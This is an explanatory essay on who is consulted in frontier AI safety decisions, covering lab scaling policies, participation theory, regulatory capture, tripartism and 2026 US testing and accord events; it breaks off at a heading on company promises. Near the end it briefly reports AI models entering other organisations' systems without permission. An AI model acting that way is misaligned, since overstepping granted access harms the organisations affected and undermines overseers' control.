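# Who is consulted on frontier AI safety decisions, and how civil society and affected communities gain a say

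## Which decisions are at issue, and the ways outsiders can take part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are often called labs. Safety decisions cover how to train, test, release, restrict, monitor or pause these models, and the rules for doing so. Company executives make most of these decisions today. Others come from narrow negotiation, in which only companies and government officials take part. Defenders of such small groups say they can act quickly and keep information secret, while critics warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. People outside the labs and government, from university researchers to hospital patients, have to live with the results, and they disagree with the labs and with one another about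 how much say they should have.

### Who decides what

Each lab sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another at systems that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors.

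OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and OpenAI itself judges which models have reached them. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because Astra was nearing that level. The rewrite may well have tightened the rules, since new monitoring came with it, but OpenAI was still revising its own standard while assessing its own model.

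Companies also first decide internally whether to release or delay a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. However, if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Public release is the last of several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for use outside it.

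Labs decide what outside testers can see. Anthropic's Risk Reports set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for accepting them. The company chooses the reports' outside reviewers, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal tie to anyone there. They get a nearly complete version of the report and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential material. This arrangement is fairly generous, but the policy requires it only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model at the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

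Technical standards, such as common methods for measuring a danger or reporting an incident, are at an early stage, and labs are writing some of the first drafts. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) proposes national and international standards under American leadership. A week later the company published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on the safety documents a developer should have to produce before continuing a large training run.

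Legislatures pass binding laws but leave much of the content to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. OpenAI addressed both requirements in May 2026 with a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

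No one fully controls the pace of AI development. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) reports that the company had also voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at some competitive disadvantage.

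### Who might be consulted

Academics study the models or their effects. Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and an embedded evaluator does this inside a lab, with access like an employee's. Civil society covers organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions, consumer groups and rights groups. Other countries' governments answer to people who may use a model or be harmed by its misuse, but who can't vote in the country where its developer is based. Workers include the labs' own staff and people whose jobs the models change. Users and their families are affected by what a chatbot says, for example to a patient or a teenager. Residents include people who live near a data centre or in a town whose council or police have adopted an AI system.

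Affected communities are people, such as workers, users, families and residents, who bear the consequences of a decision they did not make. Their knowledge differs from an expert's. An evaluator can tell whether a test is misleading, while a nurse knows what happens on a ward when the computers go down. A charity that speaks for patients may know a good deal about both, but patients did not necessarily choose it to represent them.

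AI companies already seek outside views, chiefly from people who matter to sales. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, and 58% had involved typical end users. About 28% thought their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% thought it affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Ten follow-up interviews suggested that companies mostly bring in outsiders late, to try a prototype after management has fixed its purpose. Most of the survey respondents came from an online panel and worked on many kinds of commercial AI, so the results are a guide to the industry in general but only a loose one to frontier labs.

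Experts are invited to take part more easily than the communities most affected by AI harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme with more than 45 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. One gap they identified was a lack of ways for those communities to take part.

### Why "affected" has no obvious boundary

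One rule for deciding whom to consult is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. The billionaire answers at most to American law, but his project affects everyone on earth.

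Some frontier AI decisions could affect so many people that any list of affected communities would have to include everyone. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

Affected people are hard to identify as well as numerous, because who is affected often depends on which option is chosen. Suppose a lab must either release a model that finds flaws in software or hold it back for six months. Release may expose hospitals to criminals who use the model to break in. Delay may hurt companies that would have used it to repair their own systems first. If only those affected by the actual outcome deserve a say, nobody can know whether to include the hospitals or the companies until the decision has been made. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that the principle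 must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepted that this would mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", but conceded that it was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest feasible arrangement.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but thinks it ruins the principle, because theorists wanted a rule for drawing boundaries and this reading draws none. It does not identify a second-best option either. If all of humanity cannot decide, it does not follow that a nation should decide rather than a town, because the reasons against including everyone may also count against the nation. Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. If a thousand people have something at stake and a million others vote as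 well, the thousand no longer control their own affairs. Goodin's answer was that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. That seems too hopeful, since people also vote from prejudice or from a wish to run other people's lives. In a worldwide vote on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, the families who have been through it could easily be outvoted.

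One way to protect such families is to give more weight to people with more at stake, which Angell and Huseby (2020) consider in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* raises a more radical objection. It examines five reasons why being affected might entitle someone to a say, including self-government and fairness, and rejects them all. Goodin has since shifted his focus to the character of people's dealings with one another. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, a chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), he argues that living close together used to matter because neighbours had frequent, deep, wide-ranging and predictable dealings, and that such dealings now cross borders. By that test, a person in Lagos who relies on a Californian chatbot every day has a better claim on its maker than someone who lives near the company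 but never uses the chatbot.

A modest use of the principle is probably the most workable for AI decisions. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire. If a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, whatever the remedy turns out to be. Besides a vote, the remedies they count include speaking at a council, joining a protest, having a union, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review the effects on others.

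### From information to veto

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she arranged what she had seen on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are attempts to manage people under the name of participation. Above them, in ascending order, are informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

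She called the middle group, from informing to placation, tokenism. People on these rungs may hear and be heard, but they cannot make anyone heed them, and officials can still claim to have considered all sides. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a hostile crowd to raise their hands for or against items such as a health clinic, then cited this as proof that residents had participated in a plan they had not helped to write. Giving people seats on a board still counts as placation if officials choose who gets them and can outvote them.

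A shorter scale of five levels is enough for AI decisions: information, consultation, a seat, a vote and a veto. Consultation means asking for views that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A seat is a standing place in the body that drafts or makes the decision, with access to its papers and meetings. A veto is the power to stop a decision by refusing consent. In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to release a model that finds software flaws without human help, and a patients' association wants a two-month delay so that hospitals can repair their systems first.

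1. Information: the lab publishes a summary of its tests on release day. The association learns of the danger too late to do anything about the date.
2. Consultation: three weeks before release, the lab sends the association a draft summary and invites comments. The association asks for its two months. The lab may grant them, grant a fortnight, or send a polite letter and release on schedule.
3. A seat: the association's delegate joins the release committee, reads the full results and notices that nobody has tried the model on old medical equipment. She can press the point, but only the eight other members vote.
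4. A vote: the delegate votes too. If the others split four to four, she settles the matter. If they agree, she loses eight to one.
5. A veto: the lab cannot release the model without the association's consent, so it bargains, and offers hospital security teams a month with the model before anyone else. The association can also refuse outright. In that event the banks and power companies that wanted the model for their own repairs have to wait as well.

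In practice, a group's power does not always match its level of participation. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation held only five of eleven seats on the policy committee, but no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had settled its differences with the planners. It also had more than $20,000 a month to pay for its own staff, though the council kept the final veto under federal law. Lower levels of participation sometimes work too. In an example Arnstein gives under consultation, planners in Denver intended to offer consumer education to people who bought from overpriced local shops. Residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed on new credit institutions instead.

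She meant the ladder to be provocative, and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and that a realistic version might have 150 rungs. The ladder is also difficult to apply to AI. A Model Cities neighbourhood had boundaries, and the people inside them bore most of the consequences. When a harm could reach everyone, giving one group control gives it power over everyone else, so a higher rung is not automatically fairer.

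### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions make it possible to compare a drafting process in Brussels with a negotiation in Washington:

- Who was in the room?
- What power did they have there?
- What could they see?
- What changed in the text or the decision that can be traced to them?

The first is partly about whether participants represent the wider community. A federal staff study in 1968 found that the residents who took part in Model Cities planning came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was poor evidence of what the unemployed or the young wanted. The third is listed separately because people who cannot check what the other participants say have little influence, even when they are included. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents asked why the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and only two for the black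 one. An official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. The residents endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have been decided without the outsiders. The Philadelphia case is about as clear as such evidence gets. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages that gave residents a weak advisory role. Residents wrote a replacement section that gave them shared power, and the city adopted it word for word. It is less clear why officials accepted it. A community spokesman had threatened to organise a protest against the whole application, and without that threat the officials might have rejected the same text.

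In most cases the evidence of outsiders' influence is weaker, and it can make that influence look smaller or larger than it was. A lab may drop a plan early because it expects an outcry, and then no document records the influence of the people it was worried about. Or a lab may announce a change after a consultation when it had decided on the change months before, or when a regulator and a large customer had asked for the same thing. Successive drafts help, especially when compared with dated submissions. The drafters' recollections also help, although drafters have reasons to exaggerate or play down others' contributions. Comparison with a similar decision made without outsiders is better evidence, but only a handful of labs make decisions of this kind, and their models and release dates all differ.

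## The arguments for and against small negotiations between companies and governments

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind presented their ideas for governing frontier AI at a closed lunch in Évian, France, with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes a call for a US-led coalition that would set standards and exclude China. The claim about excluding China rests largely on an unnamed source, who told CNBC what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said. The guests named in press reports were heads of government and technology executives. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nonetheless told them that the public and its democratic institutions, not only the companies that build the technology, should help decide where it goes.

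In July, Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more detailed plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. Labs would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

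The three lab chiefs want different amounts of government oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei would prefer something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day. Altman favors something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis discussed his plan with the White House, European officials and competing labs. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that the other lab leaders broadly agreed and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal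 modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A union or patients' group that wanted a place on the board would have had very little time to ask for one before officials had a draft.

Hassabis writes that questions about economic models, values and the meaning of life after AGI "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but the standards body would be "technically focused". Testing also raises questions of value. Engineers can measure how often a model breaks into a hospital network, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable, or whether hospitals should get two weeks or two months to repair their systems before the model is released.

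### Speed, secrecy and ease of agreement

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why small groups manage to act together. Each member of a small group receives a noticeable share of what the group achieves, and the others can tell if one of them does nothing. Olson cited research on committees and similar bodies in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that took none averaged 14. Five labs that agree to hold back a dangerous type of model fit this account fairly well, because each gains a good deal if the others comply and each can see what the others release.

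Moisés Naím applied a similar idea to diplomacy in a 2009 essay, *Minilateralism*. Global talks on trade and climate had been dragging on for years, and he suggested inviting the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact on a problem. For climate change, that meant roughly the twenty biggest polluters instead of nearly two hundred governments.

Naím's rule is about impact as well as size, and a coalition without China does badly on impact. Its members can agree more easily, but their rules don't bind the Chinese companies whose models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. China responded to the G7 meeting by calling for a global organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon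 Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to join American labs in testing one another's models.

The people with the most relevant technical knowledge work mainly at the labs. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, argues that close contact with industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that whether a particular relationship serves the public is an empirical question. Thaw (2014), in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture*, goes further, describing cases where strong private influence over a rule benefited the public. Hassabis's plan also draws on the labs' expertise. Labs would help develop the first tests, and the body would later build secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

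Secrecy is a stronger reason for small meetings when the subject is a specific danger. A list of unpatched software flaws found by a model is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Officials may also hold intelligence about foreign attackers that they can share only with people who have security clearance. A lab may be more candid in private, for instance about a failed safeguard, than in front of competitors, reporters and lawyers who might sue it.

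Procedures that let outsiders in also have drawbacks. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, take comments from anyone, answer the important ones and defend the result in court. Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that such rules protect legitimacy and prevent capture less directly than lawyers assume, and may worsen the problems they are meant to fix. As evidence, he says in a post for the blog Notice & Comment that Republican politicians who wanted less regulation kept proposing more procedure because they knew it would hinder regulators. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, he adds that claims about legitimacy are too vague to test, and that hearings stay in place because nobody can prove that dropping them would do no harm.

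Bagley's argument partly holds for AI. Public comment periods in the United States usually last a month or two, which would not fit inside a 30-day review of a finished model. But speed matters much less for the standing rules. A threshold for biological risk may apply to every model for years, so a few months of consultation would be short by comparison.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

Negotiators fear having many parties in a negotiation because each added party can make a deal less likely. Suppose that every party must accept the deal, and that each accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is 59% with five parties (0.9⁵) and 12% with twenty (0.9²⁰).

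This is a good argument against giving twenty parties a veto, but not against consulting them, because a party without a veto cannot stop the deal. If five parties decide and consult fifteen others, the chance of agreement is still 59%, although the talks take longer. All twenty could also have a vote. If fourteen votes are enough, the same deal passes more than 99% of the time.

The numbers are only an illustration. Parties influence one another, and after a frightening incident they may all accept together, which makes unanimity more likely than 12%. Negotiators can also change the text to win over someone who objects, so a large group may well produce a weak agreement instead of none. The same calculation also applies to the labs. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, any lab could decline to hand over its model, and if full participation matters, each lab already has something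 close to a veto.

### Capture, and why the public rarely lobbies

Olson's book is also the source of a standard argument against leaving rules to small groups. Imagine a safety rule that costs five firms $100 million each and is worth $10 each to 100 million people. The firms lose $500 million and the public gains $1 billion, so the rule is worth making. A firm that stands to lose $100 million can sensibly spend $5 million on lobbyists, so the five firms together could spend $25 million. The public could match that with 25 cents each. However, a person who pays her 25 cents will almost certainly not change the outcome, and if the rule passes, she gets her $10 whether she paid or not. A trip to a hearing would cost her more than the rule is worth to her. So almost nobody lobbies for the rule, and the firms may well defeat it.

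Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review*, describes the result in terms of free riding, where people benefit from a campaign without contributing to it. Small groups with intense interests can police free riders, but large, diffuse groups mostly cannot. Five labs' ability to cooperate makes them promising partners for a safety agreement, but also formidable opponents of any rule they all dislike. Olson allowed that large groups organise when they can offer members something extra, as unions and professional associations do. Donors can also pay for a campaign, as they do for much of civil society, which means they partly choose which diffuse interests are represented.

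AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies. Policymakers who recognise how little they know look for experts, and the main suppliers of expertise have a stake in the answer. The article uses this to warn against hasty regulation, whereas most people who worry about capture in AI want more regulation, or at least stricter rules.

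The best-known interview study of the problem, from early 2024, is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

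Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the older theory of capture, which is still popular in public debate. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have better statistics. A British policy expert worried that such debates turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a technical discipline. Both remarks apply fairly well to a standards body that promotes itself on its technical focus.

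Wei and colleagues also found that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. This weakens the argument that closed meetings encourage candour, because a lab that may admit a failure in private can also use the meeting to oppose a rule it has publicly praised.

Even so, most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and the researchers cautioned against claiming that it had. They defined capture as industry influence that results in policy harmful to the public interest, and interviewees named 14 different goals when asked what the public interest required. The sample was small and not random, and the questions covered only harmful influence. The study is a useful guide to how companies were lobbying in early 2024, but it can't show how much effect their lobbying had.

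A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, followed in June 2026. Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted corporate tactics into 27 mechanisms and searched for them in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected because they concerned capture, but in only 3% of the other 75, a sample of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The mechanisms also include hyping a product and breaking existing law, which need not involve capture. The researchers describe their work as a map of tactics and do not claim to measure how far capture has gone.

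Widening a negotiation can also bring in new special interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established groups whose income AI may threaten. A doctors' association might ask for a rule to protect patients or to protect doctors from a cheap competitor, and its submission would probably read much the same in either case.

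### Adding a public-interest group as a third party

In the article *Tripartism* (1991) and the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that does not require regulators to keep their distance from industry. They begin with a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator deals with a polluting factory. The table gives the tons of sulphur removed from the air and the cost to the firm.

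| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works towards the goal | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves money by evading, and the regulator removes more sulphur by insisting on every rule, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, they therefore end up in the bottom right corner, with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would have preferred the top left. If they meet repeatedly, they can reach the top left, because each can cooperate as long as the other does and punish the other for a lapse.

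Repeated meetings also give the firm time to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite model this by letting the regulator give some weight to the firm's interests. For example, on a shared scale from 50 (the worst outcome for either side) to 125 (the best), a firm that evades and goes unpunished gets 125, while the regulator gets 50. If the regulator punishes the firm, each gets 75. A regulator who gives 20% weight to the firm's interests values leniency at 65 (80% of 50 plus 20% of 125), which is less than 75, and so still punishes. At 40% weight, leniency is worth 80, so the regulator stops punishing.

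A regulator's having a little sympathy for the firm can also be useful. When the regulator gives the firm's interests 40% weight, it no longer wants to impose pointless extra requirements on a firm that is already cooperating, because doing so is worth 95 to the regulator and cooperation is worth 100. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. The usual precautions, such as rotating inspectors and giving them little discretion, prevent harmful capture but also destroy the cooperation.

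Their solution is to keep the relationship between the regulator and the firm but add a public-interest group as a third party. The group can see everything the regulator sees, take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate a deal, and take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator. If an official is too lenient, the group will know and can expose the official or bring the case itself. Their simplest example is a workplace where elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector, receive the report and can pursue a violation that the inspector ignores. Most Australian states had recently adopted similar reforms.

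The obvious objection is that a company can win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer with "contestable guardianship", in which many groups compete for the seat and ambitious people within each group compete to represent it. A representative who becomes too friendly with the firm can expect a rival to say so and replace her. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* replies that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtle the influence of interest groups can be. *Empowering Stakeholders* would limit such experiments to single facilities, where the participants form a community and can hold their representatives to account. The users of a chatbot in a hundred countries do not form such a community.

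Tripartism would face two further difficulties in AI. The first is secrecy. Rivals can expose a captured representative only if they can see what she saw, so Ayres and Braithwaite want information on regulatory deals to be freely available to the members of many groups, but information about a model's most dangerous abilities can't be shared that widely. If only one person from one charity has clearance to read the test results, nobody outside can tell whether she is doing her job. The second is independence. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of people at a conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

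Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical. They designed the simple version, in which one group takes part, for enforcing rules that a legislature had already settled, and they thought one group was too narrow a basis for writing the rules. In frontier AI, most of the rules are still unwritten. Hassabis's independent experts would have a seat and presumably the information, but his essay gives no outside group the right to sue. It also doesn't say who would pay for a group's lawyers and technical advisers, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought the weaker party's rights achieve little without such help.

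### Whether diverse groups decide better

People outside the labs know things that the labs do not. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting on AI governance where practitioners who work with victims of online harm complained that few people like them take part in making AI safety policy. Other speakers mentioned farmers who ask chatbots for advice on crops, and patients who ask about their health. A lab can test whether the advice is accurate, but it is less likely to know how a farmer will act on a confident answer when the nearest agronomist is a day's travel away.

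Some advocates of participation go further and claim that diversity in itself beats expertise. They usually cite a 2004 paper by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their simulations, problem-solvers, each with its own rule for where to look next, searched for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. When one got stuck, another took over from the same spot. Teams of ten chosen at random reached about 94.5 on a scale of 100, and teams of the ten best individuals reached about 92.6. The best individuals used similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool will outperform a team of the best individuals.

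The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that its conclusion follows almost directly from its conditions, which guarantee that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random team will contain all of these people, so it always succeeds. The team of the best consists of copies of one individual, who by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also thought that the simulations mainly illustrated the value of randomness in a search. In 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the problem itself. When neighbouring values resembled each other, so that skill in one place carried over to the next, random teams could lose their advantage and the experts could win.

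Thompson's criticism seems right, and it leaves little of the general claim. Everyone in the model also agrees on what counts as a better answer, whereas a lab and a patients' association may not. The case for inviting a hospital's security staff is simpler and doesn't need a theorem, because they know which machines can't be switched off for repairs and the lab doesn't.

### Consent and public support

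Accepting a risk knowingly is different from having it imposed. Defenders of small negotiations can reply that elected officials take part and consent on the public's behalf. That is a reasonable answer for citizens of the country concerned, if they can find out what their officials agreed to and vote accordingly, but it does not work for foreigners. Days before the G7 lunch, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its newest models. PYMNTS notes that this heightened European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch" and that a US-led coalition might struggle to overcome those fears.

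Critics also predict that agreements made without the public will lose its support. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said that stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey shows a demand for rules, but people may not care much who drafts them. If a narrow deal prevented a catastrophe, most would probably forgive being left out of the negotiations. The prediction is more plausible for a deal that visibly harms people who had no chance to object, for example by causing a long delay to a useful medical model. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a middle position on the labs' offer, calling it obviously self-serving but still recommending that governments accept it.

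### Whether a wider agenda weakens attention to catastrophic risk

Some people who worry most about catastrophe oppose wide participation for a different reason. New participants bring new topics, which leave less time for the original one. A two-day meeting on biological weapons might spend only half a day on them if it also has to cover biased hiring software, copyright and the electricity used by data centres. Catastrophic risks could easily lose time to other topics, because a catastrophe that has not happened yet has no victims to argue for discussing it.

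People on the other side think that catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. Participants in the February 2026 meeting, particularly those from the Global South and from front-line work, told Tewari and Hickok that safety was primarily about existing harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. Some said that too much emphasis on frontier risks could lead people to overlook these harms. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar complaint about addiction and loss of skills. It treats policy attention as a problem of triage and argues that current priorities follow corporate initiatives and technical research.

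Both sides assume that attention is scarce and that one concern crowds out another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the readers did not have to divide limited meeting time between issues, as negotiators do, and direct evidence from negotiations is lacking.

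The dispute is partly about who attends and partly about what they discuss. A chair can invite a nurses' union to a meeting about cyberattacks and keep the discussion on that topic, and the union would have plenty to contribute. It might still use its seat to bring up staffing or automation, as trade associations use theirs to bring up costs. A fixed agenda limits this but gives a great deal of power to whoever sets it. The experts interviewed in 2024 mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence.

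## Washington in 2026: an unpublished testing framework and a White House accord

The Trump administration set the agenda for talks with the labs in 2026. It produced a framework for testing models before release, which it has kept secret, and an accord on safety controls, which President Trump published the day he signed it. No outside group is known to have helped write either document.

### The testing framework

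In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. It called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so on paper a lab could refuse and release its model anyway.

Labs soon had reason to doubt that. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which alarmed European and Canadian governments shortly before the G7 lunch. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

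Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. No federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but a lab that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to ask officials first.

Two temporary interventions are too few to call a system with much confidence, and the word "licensing" also implies a more open process than this one. A drug company that applies for approval knows which agency will decide, what evidence it must submit and how to appeal, and patients' groups can find out most of this too. The public knows very little about how officials decide whether a frontier model is ready.

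Export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, are also an unusually closed way to make such a decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments, and from most court review. A hospital in Toronto that relied on one of Anthropic's models would have had no draft to read or hearing to attend.

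In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They asked only for information, the lowest of the five levels of participation. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

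Officials have good reason to keep the exact test tasks secret, but not basic facts such as which agencies take part, what a lab must hand over, who can ask for a delay, or what happens if the lab disagrees. Labs that submit models presumably know most of this already, so the secrecy mainly affects everyone else.

### The lunch on September 29

The accord followed a summer of AI accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Several lab leaders called for slower development. Trump responded that labs that held back their work could face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*).

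Trump then invited them to lunch at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised not to limit the technology's development or support calls for "guardrails". He had therefore ruled out a government-backed slowdown, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been advocating, before the lunch began.

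Six executives signed alongside Trump: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the others use. House Speaker Mike Johnson took part in the meeting, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing. Sam Altman, who gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign either, nor did any Chinese or European company. News reports of the lunch mention no union, consumer group or hospital.

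Residents near data centres were also absent, although the executives discussed them. Trump announced that the companies had agreed to soften local opposition by giving more money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. These are benefits, but some residents might have preferred a say in whether the data centres were built. Trump told reporters that the only reason to oppose a data centre was to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

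### What the companies promised

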